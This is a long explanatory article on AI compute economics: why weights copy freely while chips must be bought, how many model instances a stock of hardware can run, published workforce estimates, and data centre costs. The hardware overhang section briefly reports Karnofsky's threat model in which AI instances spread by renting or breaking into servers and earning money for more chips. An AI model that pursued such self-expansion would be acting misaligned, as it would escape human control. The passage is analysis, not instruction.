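# Copying software and buying hardware as inputs to AI progress

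## What can be copied and what has to be bought

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot is software that runs on computer chips. Anyone who has the software can copy it at almost no cost, but a developer who wants more chips has to buy or rent them. Progress in AI comes from both better software, which gets more work out of each chip, and more chips, which let the same software do more work.

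The difference matters most when economists and AI researchers ask what happens once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. The owner of a model that could do a researcher's job could copy it at will, but could only run as many copies as the available chips allowed.

### A file, and the chips that run it

The models behind chatbots produce text by repeatedly calculating what should come next. What a model has learned is stored in a long list of numbers called *weights*. During training, chips process an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's output is good. The weights are then saved in a file, much as a photograph is.

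*Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of the risks of putting AI models on users' own devices, distinguishes model files from ordinary programs. An ordinary program reaches the user as instructions that the hardware can carry out directly. A model file usually holds a description of the layers of calculation and the learned weights, so a separate program, the inference engine, has to read the file and do the arithmetic. (*Inference* means running a trained model.) The engine is no great obstacle, since the software for running released weights is relatively simple and interchangeable by design, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal analysis.

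Training a model is expensive but happens once, whereas running it costs money every time. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for a futures market in AI output, classes training as a fixed cost and inference, or running the model, as a marginal cost. Running costs recur because the model writes one *token*, a word or a piece of a word, at a time, and the chips have to work through the weights again for each token. *Counting AGIs*, an essay that estimates how many human-level AI systems a developer could run at once, uses the rule of thumb that one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. A reply twice as long therefore takes roughly twice the chip time, and each new question requires a fresh round of calculation.

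A *copy* is a duplicate of the file, and an *instance* is a copy that is running and so occupies chips. Much writing on the subject uses "copies" for both. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, an essay from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes a great advantage of AI, which is that a developer can train a model once and then serve "arbitrarily many copies" of it. A developer can duplicate the file that freely, but the available chips limit how many instances can run. In the essay's own calculation, running twice as many instances takes twice the inference compute.

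*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which models need far more computing to run than they do now, while the computing used for training stays level. Someone who stole the weights of such a model would avoid the cost of training it but would still have to pay to run it. At anything close to a leading developer's scale, running the model would cost far more than training it.

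### Why the file is non-rival and the chip is not

Economists call a good *non-rival* if one person's use of it doesn't reduce the amount available to others. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of the work for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, explains the term by distinguishing ideas from objects. One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a recipe of water, sugar, salts and a few cheap minerals that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. The recipe is an idea, so any number of parents can use it at once, but they each need their own salts, which are objects and get used up.

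Model weights and training algorithms can be copied. Any number of data centres can run the same weights at once, and a better training algorithm works as well in ten laboratories as in one. Chips have to be bought. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that a chip has a "finite throughput", so the computing power that one actor is using is unavailable to everyone else until that actor has finished.

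A developer can stop outsiders from using non-rival software by keeping its weights secret or patenting a method, but the software remains non-rival for the developer itself. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), an economic analysis of automation, it makes sense to treat inference as rival only when serving one more user takes up capacity or energy. An extra user on half-empty chips displaces nobody and costs little beyond the electricity, but once the chips are full, somebody has to wait.

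Free copying still has a large economic effect, which Jones derives from a simple thought about factories. Write output as *Y* = *F*(*A*, *X*), where *A* stands for the stock of ideas and *X* for all the objects that go into production. To double the output of a computer factory, a firm can build an identical one across the street, with the same equipment and equally skilled workers. It does not have to invent the computer again. So doubling the objects alone doubles output:

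*F*(*A*, 2*X*) = 2*F*(*A*, *X*)

and if the ideas improve as well, output more than doubles:

*F*(2*A*, 2*X*) > 2*F*(*A*, *X*)

For an AI developer, the weights and algorithms are part of *A*, and the chips and electricity are part of *X*. A company that doubles its human staff has to recruit and train every new person, while a developer that doubles its chips can load the weights it already has onto the new ones. Copying removes the cost of educating another worker, but the cost of running one does not change.

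### What sets the number of instances

Two identities, true by the definition of their terms, connect money to running models. The first gives the amount of computing capacity that a budget buys:

**physical compute = money spent × price-performance**

*Physical compute* is the calculating capacity of a developer's chips, whatever software they run, and is often measured in operations per second. These chips are specialised processors such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes as the most important physical input to training and deploying AI. *Price-performance* is the capacity that a dollar buys. It rises when engineers design a faster chip that sells for the same price, and it falls when a seller charges more for the same chip. Tom Davidson's model of AI progress for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) uses the same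 breakdown for training runs, with software quality as a third quantity. Multiplying physical compute by software quality gives *effective compute*, a measure of how much AI work the chips can do with the software available at the time.

The second identity turns capacity into running models:

**running instances = inference compute × utilisation ÷ compute per instance**

*Inference compute* is the part of physical compute that the developer sets aside for running finished models. *Utilisation* is the share of that capacity that does useful calculation. It stays below one because chips stand idle when demand is low, and even busy chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Compute per instance* is the number of operations per second that one instance needs, which is the number of operations per token times the number of tokens per second. *Counting AGIs* uses an even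 simpler version of the identity, which leaves out utilisation and divides available compute by the inference each system needs. The omission matters because a chip that does twice the operations per second may run fewer than twice the instances if its memory cannot keep up, and the full identity counts that shortfall as lower utilisation. Epoch AI's page on AI chips lists an index it developed for comparing inference hardware, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed.

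The right-hand side has no term for the number of copies of the model file. If a developer made a thousand more copies of its best model overnight, its inference compute, its utilisation and the compute that each instance needs would stay the same, so it could run only as many instances as before. Engineers who plan data centres work within the same limit. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a simulation in which each model instance can handle a set maximum rate of requests and runs on its own share of the computing nodes. The simulation adds instances as requests rise, until the nodes run out. After that, users wait longer or some requests go unserved, and making another copy of the file would not help with either problem.

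A developer can run more instances by adding chips, by moving chips from other work to inference, or by improving its software so that each instance needs fewer operations for the same output or the chips spend less time waiting. Once somebody has found a software improvement, it costs nothing per chip to apply, which is why a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software has attracted so much attention.

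### Training, experiments and inference

The chips that a developer might move to inference are already in use for other work. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, AI companies use their chips for research, training models and running them. *Training compute* is used to create a model. *Experimental compute* is used to test research ideas, for instance by training many small models to see whether a change to the algorithm helps. *Inference compute* is used to run finished models, for paying customers or for the developer's own research. An instance that works as a researcher may well need both inference compute to run and experimental compute to test its ideas.

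Writers often say "compute" when they mean only one of the three uses, and an argument that holds for one use may fail for another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is unusually explicit that "compute" in its model of automated AI research means inference compute. The model therefore leaves open whether a shortage of chips for training or for experiments could hold research back.

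Software improvements divide along similar lines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) separates gains in inference efficiency, which reduce the compute needed to run a system of a given capability, from gains in training efficiency, which reduce the compute needed to create one. Inference gains directly allow a developer to run more instances, while training gains allow it to train a more capable model on the chips it has. The two kinds of gain can occur together or separately.

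### Number, speed and capability

"Twice as much AI" can mean twice as many instances, instances that work twice as fast, or instances that can do harder things.

A given set of chips can run more instances or faster ones, because an instance needs more compute to produce more tokens per second. Chips that run a hundred instances at a given speed could run roughly fifty at double the speed, with the same total output per hour, though hardware limits how fast a single instance can go. Many slow instances work well for a job that can be split up, such as translating a thousand separate documents. One fast instance would finish a long proof sooner if each step depends on the one before, because extra instances can do little to help.

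*Capability* means which tasks a model can do at all. It depends mainly on how developers trained the model and much less on how many instances are running. A developer can have many instances attempt the same problem and keep the best answer, which sometimes lets a small model match a larger one. But Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimates how many instances one developer could run, notes that there are tasks people can do and current AI systems cannot, however much inference compute the systems use.

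Whether more of one input can make up for a shortage of another depends on how the two combine. A parcel firm's petrol vans and electric vans are *substitutes*, because if a petrol van breaks down, an electric one can do its round. Its vans and drivers are *complements*. If the firm has ten vans and three drivers, only three vans go out, and buying an eleventh delivers no more parcels because the drivers are the bottleneck. Most pairs of inputs fall between these cases. The three drivers could work longer hours or use bigger vans, for example, so the shortage of drivers would slow the firm down without stopping it.

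Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If better AI models and experimental compute are strong complements, better models will speed up research less and less unless labs also get more chips for experiments. If they are good substitutes, a lab can make up for running fewer experiments with more or better thinking. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI will progress is over how strongly these inputs complement each other, which is an empirical question.

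### A laboratory with 1,200 chips

A hypothetical laboratory owns 1,200 chips, each supplying one unit of computing capacity. It uses 600 for training, 400 for experiments and 200 for inference. The inference chips do useful work half the time, and one instance running at normal speed needs one unit. By the second identity, the laboratory runs 200 × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 100 instances, but it wants 200.

| What the laboratory does | Training chips | Experiment chips | Inference chips | Compute per instance | Instances |
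|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 400 | 200 | 1 | 100 |
| Copies the file 100 times | 600 | 400 | 200 | 1 | 100 |
| Buys 200 chips | 600 | 400 | 400 | 1 | 200 |
| Moves 200 chips from experiments | 600 | 200 | 400 | 1 | 200 |
| Halves compute per instance | 600 | 400 | 200 | 0.5 | 200 |

Buying more chips leaves all other work undisturbed, but the stock of chips is then no longer fixed. If a chip costs $20,000 (an invented figure, like the others), 200 more would cost $4 million, and the buyer would have to wait for delivery.

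The laboratory can move 200 chips from research without buying any, but it can then run only half as many experiments at a time. If it takes the chips from training instead, a training run that used to last 60 days would last 90.

The software route doesn't require buying chips or moving them from other work. Researchers first have to find the improvement, which takes time and probably some of those 400 experiment chips. Raising utilisation from a half to one would in theory have the same effect, but no laboratory keeps its chips perfectly busy, and utilisation can't rise above one. Compute per instance has no such nearby limit, and halving it a second time would give 400 instances.

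Suppose instead that the researchers make training more efficient, so the laboratory can create the same model with half the training compute. The number of instances stays at 100 until the laboratory decides how to use the 300 chips this frees. If it moves them all to inference, it can run 250 instances. If it uses them to train a larger model, that model will be more capable, but the laboratory may have fewer than 100 instances of it because a larger model needs more operations per token.

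## How many instances a stock of chips can run

A developer that has just finished training a model can use the same chips to run it. Training takes so much more computing than running one instance that those chips can support a very large number of instances. Several well-known estimates of future AI populations start from this comparison.

### From training compute to worker-years

The simplest case is a *dense* language model, which uses all of its weights for every token. Let *N* be the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in its training text.

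At two operations per weight (one multiplication and one addition), generating one token takes about 2*N* operations. Training takes about 6*N* operations per token. The chips first process the token much as they would when running the model, which takes 2*N*, and then work backwards through the layers to find out how each weight should change, which takes roughly 4*N* more. So for the whole text:

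**training compute ≈ 6*ND***

If the developer then spends the same number of operations on running the model, it gets

**tokens generated ≈ 6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D***

The size of the model cancels out. A model with ten times as many weights takes ten times as much compute to train on the same text, but also ten times as much to generate each token, so the training compute is still enough to generate three tokens for every token of training text. This also holds for the many current models that use only some of their weights for each token, as long as *N* counts only the weights in use (the *active parameters*).

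If the training text has 15 trillion tokens, running the model with as much compute as its training used yields 45 trillion tokens. To convert that into labour, we need to know how many tokens match a person's working day. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate this in two ways in their essay on digital workers. The first uses the speed of human thought, which they put at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses software tasks used by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day corresponds to between 800,000 and 8 million tokens.

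With 250 working days in a year, the 45 trillion tokens come to:

| Tokens per working day | Worker-years |
|---|---|
| 240,000 | 750,000 |
| 800,000 | 225,000 |
| 8 million | 22,500 |

A worker-year is an amount of work, so the number of workers the chips can match at any one time depends on how fast they do that work. If the training run lasted three months and the chips were as efficient at running the model as at training it, they would generate the 45 trillion tokens in another three months. At 240,000 tokens per person per working day, they would match the output of 3 million people for as long as the developer kept using them to run the model.

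### What the calculation leaves out

Developers now train models with *reinforcement learning* as well as on text. The model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. *D* doesn't account for the compute these attempts use. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates that training after the initial text stage took 40 per cent of OpenAI's training compute in 2024, and projects that it will take 95 per cent of a leading company's by the end of 2027. If a model's whole training were divided that way, the text stage would be a twentieth of the total, and the full training compute would be enough to run the model for 60*D* tokens instead of 3*D*.

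Reinforcement learning also tends to lower the number of workers a stock of chips can supply, because developers use it to teach models to reason at length before they answer. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning for each problem does less work per token, so a developer may be able to generate many more tokens and still have the equivalent of fewer workers.

The 3*D* rule also compares operations, whereas a developer has chips and time. Chips achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when they run a model than when they train one. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5 to 30 per cent for running models. Dean uses 10 per cent for serving customers in 2024 and 30 to 40 per cent when he converts a company's whole stock of chips into operations. If chips run at 40 per cent of their peak in training and 10 per cent in generation, they generate about 11 trillion tokens in the three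 months after the training run, rather than 45 trillion.

Memory makes generation less efficient than training. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chips can process many tokens together. In generation, the model has to finish each token before it can start the next, and the chips must read the weights from memory again each time. Engineers reduce this waste by *batching*, which means loading the weights once for many instances. But each instance also needs its own *key-value cache*, a record of the text it has processed so far, which grows with every token. Lee writes in *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check* that the stored context takes up memory capacity while new tokens use bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read from memory.

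Dean considers a hypothetical 2027 inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. The chip runs a model with 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes. After a reserve for other purposes, 11 terabytes remain for the caches, enough for 440 instances that hold an average of 20,000 tokens each. To write the next token for all of them, the chip reads the weights and the caches, a total of 16 terabytes. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each instance gets 45 tokens a second.

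Dean then spreads the same model over ten chips and lets only ten instances share it. There is much less to read, and ten times the bandwidth to read it with. For a thousand such chips, the two arrangements compare as follows (the last row multiplies the two above it):

| | Many slow instances | Few fast instances |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per loaded model | 1 | 10 |
| Instances sharing the weights | 440 | 10 |
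| Memory read per token | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Instances on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second, each | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, all | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

A developer can't trade the number of instances for speed at a constant rate. The fast instances are 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so the chips produce only about a fifteenth as much text in total. Even that output assumes that the ten chips can exchange data quickly enough to avoid delaying each other.

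Long contexts also reduce the number. If each instance held 262,000 tokens instead of 20,000, and its cache grew in proportion, one of Dean's chips would have room for about 34 instances rather than 440. An agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little supervision, can easily build up a record of that length. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents' needs for memory capacity and bandwidth, relative to calculation, vary substantially with the kind of task and the design of the model. Estimating the number of instances from operations alone can therefore be wrong by a large factor that varies with the kind of work.

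### Published estimates

Holden Karnofsky made one of the best-known early estimates in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He wanted to show that AI systems with only human-level abilities could rival humanity if there were enough of them. He drew on a report by Ajeya Cotra that tried to estimate how much computing an AI system would need to do a person's intellectual work. In a footnote, he assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ operations and running it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, of running time. The amount of computing used for training could therefore run several hundred million instances for a year each, which Karnofsky compares to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

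That is 400 times the 750,000 worker-years in the example above. To get 300 million worker-years from the 3*D* rule at 240,000 tokens a day, a developer would have to train on 6,000 trillion tokens. Karnofsky's figure therefore depends on training taking far more compute, relative to running, than it does for a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens. That could still be right if reinforcement learning comes to account for most of the compute used in training. Karnofsky chose inputs that fit an early arrival, around 2036, and says that Cotra's central assumptions would give an even larger population.

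Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate starts from OpenAI's stock of chips, which it puts at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip), with about 480,000 of them running models. These could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Denain and his colleagues checked this against an estimate based on usage. They assumed 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% from customers who reach the model through their own software, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day.

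Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day. That is the output of about 80 million people at the speed of human thought, or of 2.4 million to 24 million people at the rates from METR's tasks. Combining the methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that AI systems could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

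The same essay also uses an older method, dividing the available computing power by what a human brain is thought to perform. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, OpenAI's chips are equivalent to about 100,000 workers. The essay says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger. The abstract mentions "tens of millions" of workers, so the 500 may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation. Either way, the two methods give estimates that differ by well over a factor of ten for the same chips.

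In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world would have 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, and that the leading company would use 15 to 20 per cent of them. He expects the company to devote 6 per cent of its share, about a million H100 equivalents, to running AI researchers. According to his summary, that is enough for about 1 million instances at 50 times human thinking speed. He doesn't go above 6 per cent because he expects the company to have plenty of research labour but too little computing power for experiments.

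Dean's detailed table lists 600,000 instances at 430 tokens a second for the same quarter. He takes 50 times human speed to be 500 words a second, so the table's total output is about half of what the summary implies, or less if a word takes more than one token. Both the table and the summary also rely on large software gains. In the forecast, the models shrink from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. Dean describes this part of his work as much more dependent on the AI 2027 scenario than the part about chip production.

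Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a looser figure in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which *Counting AGIs* quotes. He expected the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances of it", each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and noted that this matched the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. *Counting AGIs* also quotes an estimate that developers could run about 300,000 instances of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words a second.

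The newest estimate, in Jason Li's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (Epoch AI, October 2026), covers the whole industry. Li combines the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, with serving benchmarks and the cost of an hour of an agent's work. He finds that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they use frontier models, and billions if they use efficient open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the buildout could support more agents than the US has workers. The US has roughly 160 million workers, so for frontier models this is true only at the top of Li's range.

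| Estimate | Which chips | What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes (2022) | Those that trained the model | 10¹⁴ operations a second | About 300 million, for a year |
| Epoch AI (2025) | OpenAI's inference chips | A person's working day in tokens | 7 million |
| Epoch AI (2025), brain-based | OpenAI's inference chips | 10¹⁵ operations a second | About 100,000 |
| Dean (2025) | 6% of one company's chips, late 2027 | An instance at 50 times human speed | 1 million |
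| Amodei, in *Counting AGIs* | Those that trained the model | An instance at 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All AI chips shipped through 2027 | A running agent on a frontier model | 33 to 171 million |

These estimates are closer than they look, because they count different things. One of Dean's instances, thinking 50 times as fast as a person and never stopping, does as much thinking in a day as 150 people who each work eight hours. His million instances are therefore equivalent to 150 million people on about a million H100 equivalents, or about 150 people per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI's figure of 80 million people on 480,000 H100 equivalents comes to about 167, which is surprisingly close given that Dean assumes a different model and chips that nobody has built.

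The main disagreement is over how much work a model gets done per token. Both of those figures rest on the assumption that a token from a model is worth a token of human thought. With the rates from METR's tasks, Epoch AI's figure falls to between 5 and 50 workers per chip. No single rate is right for all work. According to the essay, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than a person's thinking time would suggest, but it can need many more to debug a program. This variation is why Epoch AI's interval is so wide, and better data about the chips would do little to narrow it.

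### Measuring chips by the agents they can run

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares inference hardware, estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year, versus 2.6× for compute capacity* (November 2026), again by Jason Li of Epoch AI, applies the index to chip sales data.

The Russian technology site iXBT describes Li's calculation in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("The total power of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year"). Li compared all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. He assumed that each request comes with 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and that the model processes about a thousand new ones. On this workload, total capacity grew 4.6-fold, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Peak speed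 in 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of raw computing power, grew only 2.6-fold. Using it to track the possible number of agents would have understated the increase by more than half.

Most of the difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By mid-2026 they supplied about 73 per cent of the capacity for running agents but only 50 per cent of peak computing power. In the index, one GB300, a late Blackwell chip, counts as eight of the older H200s.

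The index estimates what the hardware could do in principle and doesn't account for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half of the predicted output. This shortfall matters more for estimating the absolute number of agents than for estimating the growth rate, unless it is larger on newer chips, which is quite possible while engineers are still learning to use them.

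A test on actual machines gives an even larger gap between the generations. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to measure how many agents a system can serve at once while answering each at an acceptable speed. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, the first round found 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of about 41 instead of 8. The minimum speed may explain some of this, because agents that an older chip serves too slowly are not counted.

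Neither ratio will hold for the next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because Nvidia's coming Vera Rubin platform scores only about 2.2 times as high as the GB300 on Epoch's index. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 already added just 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the growth of the whole installed stock over the same year.

### Hardware overhang

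The later a capable AI system is developed, the more chips will already be in place to run it, and the more instances can run from the start. Suppose that the chips installed today could run 10 million instances of a system that does a researcher's job, but nobody yet knows how to train one. If the stock of chips triples every year, as it did in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the software arrives two years from now, there will be enough chips to run 90 million instances as soon as training ends. Researchers call this a *hardware overhang*.

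Karnofsky applies the idea to a world in which people deliberately restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the available chips. The overhang would remain because the other chips would still be there, a situation he describes with Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who could rent or break into enough servers could quickly go from a few instances to a great many, using the first ones to earn money for more chips.

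It is much less clear how much of the world's stock a developer could use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of global AI computing in 2025, so others own or use most of the chips. A developer with a valuable new model might be able to outbid the current users, but its competitors would want the same chips, and a government might not release them at any price. The plausible overhang ranges from the developer's own stock to every chip that AI companies have bought and still run.

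Those chips are also already in use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If that continues, there will be no idle data centres for a new model to run in, and each new instance will displace an existing use. An overhang is still possible, since a system that can do a researcher's job may well be worth more than the chips' previous use. But the first large population of instances would run on chips moved from other work, and the people who relied on that work would be worse off.

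The age of the chips also matters, because older chips add less capacity for running agents than their raw speed suggests. Blackwell chips account for almost three-quarters of that capacity by mid-2026, even though there are large numbers of older chips. An overhang measured in operations per second will therefore look bigger than one measured in agents, at least if the agents need long contexts.

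### When each task takes a lot of computing

The same chips support far fewer instances when a model must reason for a very long time, or make many attempts and choose the best, to reach human-level results. If the system in the overhang example needed 100 times as much computing per task as expected to do a researcher's job, the chips would support 900,000 instances instead of 90 million.

Differences of this size already occur. Lee cites research in which the same model's token use on the same problem varied 30-fold, and the model could not predict its use beforehand. He also reports experiments with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at KAIST, a Korean university. An agent that repeatedly reviewed and revised its answers used 136.5 times as much GPU energy as an ordinary chatbot reply. Having the model explore several solutions in parallel instead used less than half that energy and raised accuracy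 from 67 to 82 per cent. The number of workers that a set of chips can support may depend as much on how engineers organise the work as on the chips or the model.

Token counts can also overstate how much computation a workload needs. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026) reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. As of August, the seven-day average of token use on OpenRouter was 7.3 trillion for agents and 1.4 trillion for human users. More than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, text the model had already processed. Reusing this text takes far less computation than processing it from scratch, but it still has to be kept in memory. An agent with a long history may therefore need little extra computation but as much memory as a dozen agents with short ones.

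A stock of chips can run the most instances on short, separate jobs that a model can do at the first attempt and without having to work fast. But AI research projects run for days or weeks, agents have to keep track of a lot of earlier work, and a developer in a race would want fast answers. Estimates of the number of instances based on the speed of human thought are probably too high for AI research, at least when models first become able to do it.

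## What it costs to add hardware

A developer that wants more instances without taking chips from other work has to pay for new hardware. It has to pay for much more than the chips, and it often has to commit the money a year or two before it can use them.

### From a budget to a working chip

An Nvidia H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI, down from $30,000 two years earlier. That price covers the chip and its built-in memory. The buyer also needs a server, a network to connect the chip to others, and a building with cooling and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which is enough power for roughly a million American homes. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion, and the other $14 billion pays for the building, electrical and cooling equipment, land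 and labour.

Other estimates are similar. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity as high as $50 billion, according to The Information. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* uses a 2026 model to estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year in operating expenses. Spreading the up-front cost over the life of the equipment brings the total to $8.5 billion a year. Only about a tenth of that is operating expenses, so an owner saves very little by leaving chips idle.

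Much of the money spent on chips goes to memory makers. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory accounted for 63 per cent of AI chip component costs by May 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Power also costs more than expected from a chip's specifications. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips because the servers, network and cooling also need electricity.

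OpenAI and Anthropic avoid most of the up-front cost by renting. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that they own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. But someone still has to buy the chips, and that buyer wants to know that the company renting them will keep paying.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement. In November 2025 Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year, announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. To pay for the chips, investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic defaults, the lenders have a claim on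 the machines, and Broadcom, which supplies the machines, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Five more companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the data centres.

Broadcom guarantees the largest part of the chip loan, which carries 5.75 per cent interest. The part without the guarantee carries 8.5 per cent, both because it lacks the guarantee and because its lenders are repaid last.

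A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Installing the chips then takes between a few weeks and three months. In Anthropic's case, the machines arrive in about 16 batches, and the lenders expect to have paid out $24 billion by the summer of 2027, more than a year and a half after the announcement. Anthropic signed a further deal in April 2026 for about 3.5 gigawatts, with delivery starting in 2027 (Quartz, 2026). A developer that needs more instances next month can only rent chips that are already installed.

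### How fast hardware is growing

Epoch AI's latest estimates cover the whole path from the price of a chip to the spending of a single developer:

| Quantity | How Epoch AI defines it | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | Peak computing power per dollar of the chips sold each quarter, in constant 2025 dollars | Grows 1.49× a year | 2023 to 2025 |
| New computing power | Combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter | Grows 2.5× a year | Since 2024 |
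| Stock sold | All AI chips sold so far, in H100 equivalents | About 20 million | End of 2025 |
| Stock in operation | The same, less chips not yet installed | 12 to 16 million | End of 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending | Compute and infrastructure | Nearly $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |

The price-performance figure is higher than the 30 per cent a year that Epoch AI was still using as a historical average in May 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent a year. Comparing only the first and last quarters of the data gives about 40 per cent, near the bottom of that interval. Epoch AI also finds that growth came in spurts. From early 2023 to mid-2024, a dollar bought only about 6 per cent more computing power each year, so a developer gained almost nothing by postponing a purchase from 2023 to early 2024. Then Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market, and the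 amount a dollar bought roughly doubled in a year. A developer that waited from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 got more than twice as much for its money.

These figures also depend on who is buying. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e supplies about two and a half times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google designs its own chips and pays only its manufacturing partners, whereas a buyer of Nvidia chips also pays Nvidia's profit margin. An outside customer would probably pay more for TPUs than Google does.

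The computing power added each year can grow because buyers spend more or because each dollar buys more. The sales in Epoch AI's table add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, an increase of 63 per cent. Each dollar bought 91 per cent more computing power in 2025 than in 2024. Together, these increases roughly tripled the computing power added, and better chips contributed more than extra spending.

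That year was unusual because a new generation of chips replaced an old one. At the longer-run rates, computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and price-performance by 1.49, so spending has to grow by a factor of about 1.7. Capital spending by the *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud and internet companies, has been growing at about this rate, 70 per cent a year. They spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the whole year and more than $1 trillion for 2027.

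Growth was faster in 2023, when new computing power rose about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips. Google's supply was not slowing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, which was twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before and a tenth of the computing power of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

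Anthropic's compute spending has grown much faster than the industry's. It spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion, about 23 times as much, in a single quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending grows 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×.

### Why the leading developers can't outgrow the world for long

Some of a leading developer's growth comes from taking over a larger part of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so its share of the stock grew by about a third:

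**growth of a developer's compute = growth of the world's stock × growth of the developer's share**

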